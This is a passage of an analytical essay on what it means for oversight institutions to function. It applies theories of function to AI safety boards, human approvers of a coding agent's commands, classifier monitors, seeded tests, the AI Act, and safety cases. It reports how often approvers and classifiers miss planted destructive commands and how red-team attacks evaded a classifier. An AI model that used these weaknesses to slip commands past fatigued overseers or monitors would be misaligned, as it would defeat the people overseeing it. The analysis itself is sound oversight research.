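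To show how a status differs from a physical barrier, Searle imagines a village wall that decays into a line of stones. If people still accept that they may not cross it, the line does what the wall once did. The company might go through the same change. At first its software will not install a version on customers' servers without a password that only the board knows. Later the company removes the password requirement, but managers still wait for the board's approval. The board has the same power as before, but that power now rests entirely on acceptance.

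Searle also distinguishes certifying from authorising. A driving test certifies that somebody can drive, and a licence authorises her to do so. The board's approval should certify a version, by establishing that it is safe enough, and authorise its release. If the members sign without reading the test results, they certify nothing, but the managers have the same permission to release the version as if the members had read them.

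The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* raises the objection that acceptance may be unnecessary. If people regularly use squirrel pelts as a medium of exchange, the pelts are money, and saying that people also accept them as money adds nothing. The objection is weaker for a veto that nobody has used. Since there is no regular use, the veto has to consist in what people accept or would do.

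### Rules in equilibrium

Searle's formula explains what a veto is, but not why managers would keep respecting one. Guala and Hindriks (2020), in *Institutions and Functions*, note that people follow some rules and ignore others. They repeat a saying that traffic lights are regulations in Milan, suggestions in Rome and decoration in Naples, although the written rules are the same in all three cities. Their explanation is that an effective rule is in equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by breaking it while everyone else follows it.

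Guala and Hindriks use the example of a crossroads where two drivers, Ann and Bob, often meet. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second. The payoffs of 2 and 3 are from Guala and Hindriks, and the zeros are a simplifying assumption.

| | Bob stops | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Ann goes | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Ann could always give way to Bob. That is an equilibrium, because if Bob goes, she gets 2 by stopping and 0 by going. But it is unfair to Ann, and the reverse is unfair to Bob. If they both toss coins, half the time they will both stop or both go, and each gets 1.25 on average.

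A traffic light makes a new rule possible, "stop if red, go if green". If each driver sees green half of the time, each gets

½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5

on average. Neither gains by cheating. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so she gets 2 by stopping and 0 by going.

The board's decisions could work like the light. The rule is to release a version if the board approves it and hold it if the board refuses. Suppose engineers will not install a refused version, lawyers will not sign contracts for it, and everyone expects the others to follow the rule. A sales manager who tried to release it alone would fail and cause a quarrel, so she does better to wait, even if she thinks the board is wrong.

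Guala and Hindriks apply this theory to institutions. They take an institution's selected-effect function to be the cooperative benefit that explains why it persists. Money persists because it lets a butcher who wants vegetables buy them from a gardener who doesn't want meat. They also recognise a teleological function, which is to secure some value through norms. Traffic lights, for example, secure fairness as well as a smooth flow of cars.

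The two functions can differ. Unequal roles for men and women may persist because they help couples earn money and raise children, even though they treat women unjustly. Someone who judges these roles by how well they secure equality uses a standard that doesn't help explain why the roles exist. The theory doesn't determine which values to apply, and its defenders consider this an advantage because people with very different politics can use the theory.

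In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) argues that an earlier version of the theory cannot account for rights. That version analysed property through two instructions: use a piece of land if you occupied it first, and don't use it if someone else did. Searle objects that these instructions do not imply that anybody has a right to the land, and that the right appears only when Hindriks and Guala summarise them. He also argues that promises don't fit the model. His only reason for driving on the right-hand side of the road may be that everyone else does, but his obligation to keep a promise doesn't depend on whether other people keep theirs.

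Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Understanding institutions*, answer that simple rules of precedence are continuous with complex institutions such as property. They also think that a theory of institutions should be compatible with different explanations of how people override selfish desires. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, points out that defining institutions is a different task from understanding them, which removes some of the disagreement. Searle is correct that a manager who waits only because she could not release the version alone has not thereby recognised the board's right to refuse it. But a regulator also needs to know whether managers would still wait if a release were worth a hundred million dollars, so she has to look at their incentives as well as their duties.

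### Goods that institutions ought to provide

Miller gives moral considerations a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he analyses institutions through joint actions, in which several people pursue an end that each of them has but none can achieve alone. An army's joint actions are layered. A mortar squad jointly destroys the enemy's guns, pilots jointly provide air cover, infantry jointly take the ground, and together these actions win the battle. In the same way, the company's testers measure how many destructive commands get through, the board judges the results, and the managers hold back a version that fails.

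Miller holds that the ends that define institutions are also collective goods, such as health for hospitals and security for the police, and that institutional rights rest largely on the needs these goods meet. A surgeon's right to transplant hearts, for instance, rests on her patients' need for new ones. The board's right to refuse a release would rest on customers' need to keep their data.

This approach gives a clear standard of failure. A corrupt police force may exist mainly to enrich its officers, but according to the encyclopedia that would not be a legitimate function. The approach is less convincing as a definition, because professors may care only about prestige, and the members of a safety board only about their fees. Miller allows an end to be implicit in what people do, or dormant for a time, but it is hard to attribute even an implicit end to someone who has never cared about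 it.

Guala and Hindriks also identify types of institution by their functions, but they don't require anybody to have the function in mind. They argue that two couples who go through the same ceremony are both married, even if only one couple wants to continue the institution of the nuclear family. That seems right for marriage but is less obvious for a safety board, since a board whose members neither pursue safety nor promote it by accident hardly counts as a safety board.

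### Benefits that may explain nothing

Explaining an institution by its benefits is risky, because almost everything benefits somebody. Jon Elster's 1982 paper *Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory* attacks Marxists for explaining social arrangements this way and recommends game theory instead. According to *The New York Review of Books*, Elster thinks such explanations make no sense without a precise account of how individual choices bring about the result.

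For Elster, a functional explanation requires five things. Let X be an institution, Y an effect of it, and Z a group:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise that X causes Y.
5. Y maintains X through a feedback loop that passes through Z.

Suppose that the safety board costs the company $400,000 a year but reassures investors, so the company pays half a percentage point less interest on $200 million of debt, saving $1 million a year. The saving might have nothing to do with why the board still exists. Perhaps nobody has noticed it, and the board survives because closing a committee takes effort and looks bad. To show that the saving explains the board's survival, somebody would have to trace how one led to the other. They might find that investors read the board's annual report and ask for less interest, the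 finance director notices, and the directors renew the board's budget because of what she tells them.

Once the finance director has noticed, the third and fourth conditions may fail. The directors now keep the board to reassure investors, so their intentions explain why it persists. Elster accepts explanations of that kind, but he objects to inferring the loop from the benefit alone. Hindriks and Guala can accept this objection, because a selected-effect function already requires that the benefit explain why the institution persists. They would still have to show that it does so for each institution.

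The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. If companies regularly kept boards that reassured investors and closed those that didn't, that would be some evidence that they kept the boards because of the reassurance. But the pattern alone would not establish this explanation, because rich companies may find it easier both to borrow and to pay for boards.

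In 1949 the sociologist Robert Merton distinguished an institution's functions from its members' intentions. He called a function manifest if participants intend and recognise it, and latent if they do neither. In his best-known example, the Hopi perform ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies do not bring rain, but they have the latent function of gathering a scattered group and strengthening its sense of unity.

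For Merton, functions are actual consequences. If the board has never stopped or discouraged an unsafe release, stopping them is its official aim but not one of its functions, manifest or latent. Reassuring investors is a latent function if nobody planned or noticed it, and a manifest one if the founders set up the board partly for that purpose. The distinction between manifest and latent works badly when only some of the people involved intended the effect, as when the finance director planned to reassure investors but the board's members have never thought about it.

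Meyer and Rowan suggested in 1977 how an institution could survive without doing its official job. Organisations adopt structures that people around them regard as proper, which makes the organisations look legitimate and helps them get money and support. They keep these structures separate from their daily work and avoid inspecting the results closely. This is the kind of mechanism Elster wants. It also predicts that a company would take care over its board's charter and choose eminent members, but would not measure how well they detect bad versions. If the company did measure this, that would be some evidence against the explanation.

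### Beer's slogan

The management theorist Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. He meant this to correct official statements of purpose, and added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do.

The slogan makes a good deal of sense. Founders' speeches are poor evidence of what an institution will do next year, and its record is usually better evidence. If a board approves bad versions for years and the directors know but change nothing, it is reasonable to suspect that they want it to. The slogan also discourages people from excusing every bad result as an accident.

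Taken literally, though, Beer's claim that a system's purpose is what it does implies that no institution can fail at its purpose. If a fire brigade arrives too late for half of its fires, then doing so is its purpose, and the late arrivals are not failures. Buying a faster engine would change the brigade's purpose rather than help the brigade fulfil it. This reading also conflicts with Beer's own remark about constant failure, because a system can fail only at something other than what it does.

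Taken literally, the slogan also has the old problem of heart sounds, because it counts every effect as a purpose. The board's purposes would then include using electricity and filling a meeting room. A weaker claim is more defensible. Once the people who control a system know what it does and could change it, what it continues to do is good evidence of what they are willing to keep it for.

### A board that has never refused

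Suppose that the safety board has met for three years, approved all 12 versions that the company submitted, and reassured investors. Its charter requires it to refuse any version for which at least 1% of the unauthorised destructive commands ran in tests. This record is consistent with at least three invented histories:

- *Good versions:* all 12 versions passed the tests easily, and the board would have refused one that failed.
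- *Deterrence:* engineers scrapped four other versions because they expected the board to refuse them.
- *Rubber stamp:* three of the 12 versions failed the tests, and the board approved them anyway.

If the veto deterred the company from releasing failing versions, the board has a causal-role function relative to the goal state that no failing version reaches customers, because the company would have released four such versions without the board. If all the versions were good, the board made no difference to that goal state, but it was a working backup. In either case, the lack of refusals does not show that the veto is empty. Miller similarly says that a particular tool can keep its function even if nobody has ever used it, whereas tools of a design that nobody has any use for are "mere ornaments". Guala and Hindriks likewise distinguish dormant institutions from rules that people systematically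 ignore.

The accounts disagree most about the rubber stamp, so the table gives their verdicts for that history.

| Account | Function of the board | Is the board failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Reassuring investors, relative to the goal state of borrowing cheaply | The account has no standard of failure |
| Status function | Deciding which versions the company may release | Yes, because its members neglect a duty |
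| Selected effect | Reassuring investors, if a feedback loop shows that this keeps the board in existence | Not while investors remain reassured |
| Teleological | Protecting customers, if we judge the board by that value | Yes |
| Miller's collective good | Protecting customers' data | Yes, and it may not be a genuine safety board |
| Design | Stopping unsafe releases, as the founders intended | Yes |
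| Merton's consequences | Reassuring investors, whether as a manifest or a latent function | Not at that, but it has harmful effects too |
| Meyer and Rowan's legitimacy | Making the company look responsible | Not while outsiders believe in it |
| Beer's slogan, taken literally | Approving every version, reassuring investors and everything else it does | No, and it never could |

Most of these verdicts are compatible because they are about different questions, as were the verdicts on the model component that recognised automatic tests. The founders wanted the board to stop unsafe releases, its votes bind the managers, and it still exists because it reassures investors.

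Some conflicts remain. Nobody can accept Beer's slogan literally and also say that the board is failing.

The views also conflict over whether this is a safety board at all. On Miller's view it may not be, because nobody in it pursues the good that defines such boards. Guala and Hindriks think an institution may belong to a type even if it performs only some of the type's usual functions. But they warn against unlimited flexibility, using the example of the emperor Caligula, who made his horse a priest. Suppose safety boards usually stop bad versions, coordinate launch dates and reassure outsiders. This board does only the last two. But outsiders find it reassuring because they expect it to stop bad versions, so it is hard to treat that function as optional.

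Hindriks and Guala may also disagree with Meyer and Rowan about why the board persists. The company pays less interest, but the investors are taking a risk they do not know about. If they lose money when customers sue, they have gained nothing from the arrangement. The board then persists because the investors believe they benefit, not because they receive a cooperative benefit. If only the company's managers were said to cooperate and benefit, almost any successful deception would count as cooperation among the deceivers.

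Why the board survives matters to a regulator even if she judges the board only by its charter. If the board exists because it reassures investors, it will probably last as long as its approvals look credible, whether or not they are. But investors who understand the risks might find one well-explained refusal more reassuring than 12 approvals, in which case the same mechanism would favour a stricter board.

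### A written deployment policy

The accounts apply similarly to the company's deployment policy. A text (X) counts as company policy (Y) within the company (C) once the directors adopt it, and managers then have a duty to follow it. The policy's contribution depends on what people would have done without it.

The policy constrains the managers if it stops them from releasing a version that they would otherwise have released. It coordinates their work if it settles which tests come first and who announces the result. Engineers, lawyers and sales staff need to know this even if they are all willing to wait for the tests, so a policy can coordinate them even if nobody is ever tempted to break it. The policy works as a signal if it leads outsiders to think that the company is careful. The signal is informative only if a careless company would find the policy harder to adopt or keep than a careful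 one would. Almost any company can publish a page of good intentions, so doing that is weak evidence of care.

Suppose the policy has never delayed a release but has saved the staff many arguments about procedure. The people who wrote it wanted it to constrain the managers, so that is its design function. If the company keeps it because it prevents those arguments, its selected-effect function is to coordinate, and by Miller's standard it should still protect customers. All three claims can be true. There may have been nothing to constrain, so someone who applied Beer's slogan would be wrong to infer from the lack of delays that the policy was never for constraining anyone. That conclusion would be much more reasonable if managers had wanted to release a failing version and had rewritten the policy that week to permit it.

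## Whether oversight performs its assigned function

The company's charter gives its safety board the job of refusing versions that fail the tests, and a job description requires the approver to reject destructive commands. These documents assign functions, but they are not evidence that the board or the approver performs them. Establishing that requires finding out whether the outcome would have been different without the board or the approver.

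### What would have happened otherwise

The company can test almost directly whether the approver performs its assigned function, by running a copy of a customer's server without it. The board is harder to test because it makes only about four decisions a year, and nobody can release the same version both with and without its approval.

The easiest figure to collect is how often a reviewer refuses, but it is a poor guide. Let p be the share of submitted cases that are bad, c the share of bad cases that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of good cases that he refuses by mistake. His refusal rate is

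r = p × c + (1 − p) × f.

Someone who knows only r cannot work out c. Suppose one command in 1,000 is destructive and an approver refuses 3% of all commands. He may be refusing every destructive command and about 2.9% of the harmless ones, or no destructive commands and slightly more than 3% of the harmless ones.

A board's refusal rate is even less informative, because p depends on the board. The better the board deters engineers from submitting bad versions, the fewer it has to refuse, so the record of 12 approvals and no refusals could come from a very effective board or from one that approves everything.

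Changes to submissions help distinguish these boards. The company could compare the first draft of each version with the one that reached the board. If engineers repeatedly reduced the share of destructive commands that ran in tests from about 1.4% to 0.8% in the weeks before a meeting, and their messages mention the board's 1% limit, the board probably affected what they submitted. But they may only have tuned the version to pass the tests, so the company should also try the final version on commands that the engineers have never seen.

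Seeded test cases measure c directly, because the tester knows which cases are bad. The company could plant 200 destructive commands that won't run even if the approver accepts them. If he rejects 180, his catch rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. To test the board, the company could resubmit an old failing version's results under a new name. A refusal would show that the members read test results, but it would show that they could resist pressure from managers only if the managers also thought the version was real and were eager to launch it.

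A third source of evidence is a comparison with unreviewed decisions. Suppose the company has a second product outside the board's authority. Before the board existed, 6 of 12 releases of the first product and 5 of 12 releases of the second would have failed the current tests. Afterwards, 1 of 12 and 3 of 12 would have failed. Bad releases fell by five for the first product and by two for the second, so the board may account for the difference of three. This assumes that the two products would otherwise have improved equally, and with so few releases the difference could easily be due to chance.

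If only large updates go to the board, the company could instead compare updates just above the size limit with those just below it, which should be similar apart from the review. Engineers may spoil this comparison by splitting a large update into small ones, but if they do, they evidently expect the review to burden them in some way.

### What a human overseer needs

Tests like these show how often an approver catches destructive commands, but not why he misses the rest. One way to find out is to check him against a set of conditions for effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main aim of human oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The last column of the table applies them to the coding agent.

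| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the approver could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to affect the system, or its effects, in the relevant respect | His "reject" button works only after the command has run |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including what would reduce the risk | His screen does not show which server the command will run on |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available action and carry it out | He has read 400 commands since breakfast and can no longer concentrate |
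| Fitting intentions | An intention to reduce risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight | His bonus depends on how quickly jobs finish |

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. Some companies employ a reviewer partly to have somebody to blame. If that reviewer has two seconds to approve each command, he probably lacks epistemic access, and the company would be blaming someone who wasn't responsible.

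Overseers without a meaningful choice seem to notice that they lack one. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These findings measure how participants felt, so they don't establish how well anyone oversaw the drone, since an overseer can feel well informed and still miss a fault.

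The four conditions don't replace a test of the outcome. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. By "sufficient" knowledge or power they mean enough for the context, but they leave open how much that is. The conditions also describe the overseer, not her effect on the outcome. If the classifier blocked every destructive command, an approver could meet all four conditions without affecting the outcome.

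An overseer can also reduce risk without intending to. For example, an approver who would be pleased if customers lost their data might know that the company plants test commands. Since he couldn't tell which commands were tests, he would reject every destructive one he saw. He would perform his assigned function, but only as long as the company kept testing him. His intentions matter because they affect what he would do in other circumstances.

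The conditions are most useful for explaining a bad result and choosing a remedy. Sterz and colleagues point out that a remedy may have mixed effects. An overseer who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may leave a bad output alone because she doubts she could explain the override. They also suggest that overseers might form their own view of a case before seeing the system's output, so that the output does not influence them.

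*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, adds ideas from the psychology of work. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but argues that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes human involvement as a safeguard that people increasingly see as necessary when machines make decisions about individuals. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

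The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table summarises the text the European Parliament approved in 2024 and shows which conditions Sterz and colleagues relate each item to.

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Related conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
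| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power, self-control |

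The Act contains little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, though its penalties give people a motive to comply. Sterz and colleagues find the list of requirements uneven. The stop button is specific, but understanding a system's limits could mean many things. The list covers the system's output but not its input, and an overseer may need to understand both. It also names only automation bias out of many psychological biases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice.

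The list is about what the overseer is able to do. A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and overseers at the hospital or bank using the system could still never catch an error. The first paragraph of the article also requires the oversight to be effective. Sterz and colleagues read this as a minimum threshold, which measures meet only if they can reduce risk. They expect that courts will have to settle what "effective" means. Seeded tests would be good evidence in such a dispute, since they measure how many errors overseers catch with the provider's tools.

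### Recruiters and lenders

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human overseers correct a discriminatory AI system. They ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and also held interviews and workshops. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, some from a system designed to be fair and others from a generic, discriminatory one.

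The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either system. If they had been filtering out discrimination, they should have rejected the discriminatory system's advice more often. The researchers conclude that human oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating.

Overseers can affect outcomes even if they follow both systems equally often. If they followed 70% of each system's recommendations and decided the other 30% of cases themselves, they would dilute the discriminatory system's bias even without noticing it, but they would also dilute the fair system's fairness. The EU Policy Lab reports that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it, as we would expect if the professionals had some bias of their own. In this experiment, then, the choice of system did more to reduce discrimination than the presence of an overseer.

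Lack of epistemic access may explain part of the result. Discrimination is often a pattern across many decisions, and one rejected application can look the same whether or not the system is fair. A conscientious recruiter with full power to override the system may still be unable to see what is wrong if she sees one recommendation at a time. If so, showing her the rejection rates for men and women might help more than telling her to be careful.

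### Approving a coding agent's commands

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are real counterparts of the invented approver. In manual mode, the agent asks them for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users click without reading. It may be right, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a careful user should approve nearly all of them, perhaps more than 97%. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, because users do push back on some proposals. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they wanted, rather than because it is dangerous.

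The approval rate covers only the permission requests that still appear, and many users have turned off some or all of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission requests, and 5% of active users of the command-line version have a rule that allows any shell command.

Anthropic used a seeded test to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

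The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which replaces most permission requests in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
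|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Judged by a removal test, the testers performed their assigned function to some extent. If software had approved everything automatically, 143 more dangerous commands would have gone through. But with the classifier already in place, adding a tester would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

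The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Their overall catch rate was 13.6%, so they would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. A safety case that applied the overall rate to these commands would overstate the testers' contribution by a factor of more than two.

Fatigue seems to matter as well. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the testers had causal power throughout but probably lost some self-control. They may not be typical, because they weren't working on their own code, which people may guard more carefully.

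Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded the harm. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the seeded test because users may have chosen the two modes for different kinds of work, and the pipeline may have flagged the two groups for different reasons.

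Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, so an independent repetition of the experiment would be valuable. Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is consistent with its results, since examining three important changes a day is a different job from answering hundreds of requests. But the experiment did not measure the catch rate for people who review only a few important changes.

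Anthropic also cites a refusal by the classifier in about 10% of one customer's sessions as evidence that the classifier works. But a high refusal rate may come from dangerous commands or from false alarms, and the rate alone can't distinguish between them.

### Whether a policy made the difference

A release policy is harder to test than an approver, because nobody can stage large numbers of trial releases. The usual evidence is that a policy set a condition, a model met it and the company acted. That evidence doesn't show whether the policy changed what the company did or the company used the policy's terms to record a decision it would have made anyway.

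OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra in 2026 after the model reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities under the company's own policy. This is what we would expect if the policy caused the restriction. But a company with a model that is very good at attacking computers has other reasons to limit access, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting its reputation. An internal launch plan from before the classification would help separate these explanations. If the plan already contained the same limits, the classification probably did not cause them.

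Even then, the policy might have served to inform OpenAI's managers. If the company tested for dangerous cyber skills only because the policy required it, the managers might not otherwise have known that there was anything to restrict. The policy would have performed that function even if they needed no rule to decide how to respond.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A cancelled release is ambiguous in the same way as an approval, though it looks like better evidence that oversight works. Managers who are worried about a model can shelve it even if no rule requires them to. The policy made the difference only if some of them wanted to release the model and gave way because of the policy. Minutes of the discussion could show this, but a public announcement that cites safety usually could not, because the company would have reason to write the same announcement in either case.

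Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, published in 2026, removed a commitment to pause. The removal suggests that people at the company thought the commitment might one day bind them, or at least embarrass them, since they would not need to delete a rule that could never inconvenience them. It also shows that the commitment could last only as long as the company was willing to keep it. The people who removed it may have had good reasons. For instance, they may have come to think that a pause by one company would achieve little. But a commitment that a company can withdraw gives outsiders limited assurance that the company will keep it when doing so is hardest.

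Applying the old text to what Anthropic has done since would show whether the removal mattered. If the company has gone ahead in circumstances where the old version required a pause, then either the removal changed its conduct or the company would have broken the commitment had it stayed in place. If no such circumstances have arisen, the old commitment, like a backup that nobody has needed, would have been idle during this period.

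Changes to a product can be clearer evidence of whether oversight works than a decision to release it. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had the safety organisation Apollo Research attack auto mode's classifier in a two-week pilot. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

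Here the outside testers evidently affected the product, but it is much less clear that any test could have stopped the launch. Anthropic's announcement does not mention any result that would have led it to keep manual approval as the default. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes.

### The White House accord

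On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that assigns oversight functions inside each company. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
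3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. An auditor's report that a monitor does not work therefore has an effect only if someone in the company repairs the monitor or holds back the model. The committee could require this if its members used the board's authority over managers.

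The auditor is also assigned only to check whether controls operate as intended, which they can do even if the company intended little. If a company intends its monitor to detect half of a model's attempts to enter other people's computers, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended, even though the other half go unnoticed. By December the White House was describing a larger job. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could check the controls well without monitoring model safety at all.

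Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, an assessor might review controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its review, and so reassure customers while finding very little. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her examples are still plausible.

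When officials and companies met on 3 December 2026 to set dates, there was no performance to assess yet. CNA reports that by 31 December the companies were to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Even if a company met every date, nobody would yet know whether the people it had appointed made any difference.

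The auditors' later work could provide better evidence. A company could switch off a monitor in a test environment without telling its auditor, and see whether she noticed. It could also record which controls it changed because of her findings, and whether those controls then caught more planted attacks. The most informative evidence about the committee would be how it handled a serious finding that managers wanted to ignore because the fix would delay a valuable release.

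## How function claims work in a safety case

A test may show how often an approver catches destructive commands, but the result is a reason to think a system is safe only if someone connects it to a claim about that system. Safety cases do this with a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust.

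### The coding agent's tree

In this small safety case for the coding agent, each indented line supports the line above it.

- Claim: in normal operation, fewer than one in 100 of the unauthorised destructive commands that the model produces run on a customer's server.
  - Argument: such a command runs only if both barriers miss it, so the share that runs is at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.
    - Claim: every command goes to the classifier and, if the classifier passes it, to the approver, and none runs before he decides.
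      - Evidence: the software's settings and a year of logs.
    - Claim: the classifier misses at most 5% of destructive commands.
      - Evidence: tests on labelled commands.
    - Claim: the approver misses at most 10% of the destructive commands that the classifier passes.
      - Evidence: tests with planted commands.

Function claims appear in three places in this tree. The first is the definition of the system. The company included the classifier, the approver and the software that holds commands because they help to stop destructive commands. It left out the billing software, even though it also handles every job.

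Function claims also appear in the list of safeguards, where calling the classifier and the approver "barriers" assigns each a function. The list also leaves out things that contribute to safety. Suppose the approver notices most of the dangerous commands because his screen shows the server's name in red whenever the server holds live data. Nobody has assigned the red lettering a function, so a designer who changes the colour will not think to check the safety case.

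The last place is the credit for each safeguard, which is the share of the risk that the safeguard is assumed to remove. In the tree, the classifier is assumed to stop 95% of destructive commands, and the approver 90% of the rest.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want each step in such a tree to be deductive, meaning that the higher claim must be true if the lower claims are. They put any condition that a step needs into a separate "side-claim". For the two miss rates, the condition is that the approver's rate refers to commands the classifier has already missed, and the tree states this in its claim about him. Without that condition, the claim would be "the approver misses at most 10% of destructive commands", and the top claim could be false even if every statement below it were true.

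### Safety functions and failure on demand

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a safety function as what a safety system or other risk-reduction measure is meant to do to achieve or keep a safe state of the equipment under control, with respect to a specific hazardous event. For example, a valve's safety function may be to close when the pressure in a tank passes ten bar, so that the tank does not burst.

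This definition supplies most of the elements of Weber's formula. The part is the valve with its pressure sensor, the activity is closing, the system is the tank with its protection, and the goal state is an intact tank. The words "meant to" make this a design function, which the valve keeps even when it has rusted open. Engineers therefore need a separate measure of how well the valve works, usually the probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion when the safeguard has to act.

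Suppose the valve sticks open once in 50 years on average, nobody can see that it has stuck, and a technician tests it every year. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action for a share

1/50 × 1/2 = 0.01

of the time. Its probability of failure on demand is 1%. If the pressure rises too high once in ten years, the tank bursts about once in 1,000 years instead of once in ten. The safety case can credit the valve with reducing the risk by a factor of 100.

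For safeguards that face at most one demand a year, IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the safeguard reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

This table doesn't apply to the coding agent's two barriers, because they may face several demands a day. Their combined miss rate of 0.005 therefore doesn't place them at level 2. For frequent demands, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. If five destructive commands get past the barriers in a year, they fail about once every 1,750 hours, which is too often for level 1. The standard also has requirements for how people design and develop the equipment, so a low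 failure rate alone isn't enough for any level.

A deeper difference is that a stuck valve fails whatever caused the pressure to rise, while the classifier fails because of what a particular command says and will miss the same command if it is repeated. Its 5% failure rate therefore depends on the mix of commands it receives. Aviation has a suitable rule for this kind of component. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, the US aviation regulator certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane that will operate in a specific context.

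They also distinguish how safe a system is judged to be from how confident anyone can be in that judgement. If one company reports a 10% miss rate from ten planted commands and another reports the same rate from 1,000, the approver has the same estimate for both but much stronger evidence for the second.

### Five commands or 45

Suppose the coding agent does 10 million tasks a year, and the model proposes an unauthorised destructive command in one task out of 10,000. The barriers then face 1,000 demands a year. If the classifier misses 5% of them and the approver independently misses 10%, the number that run is

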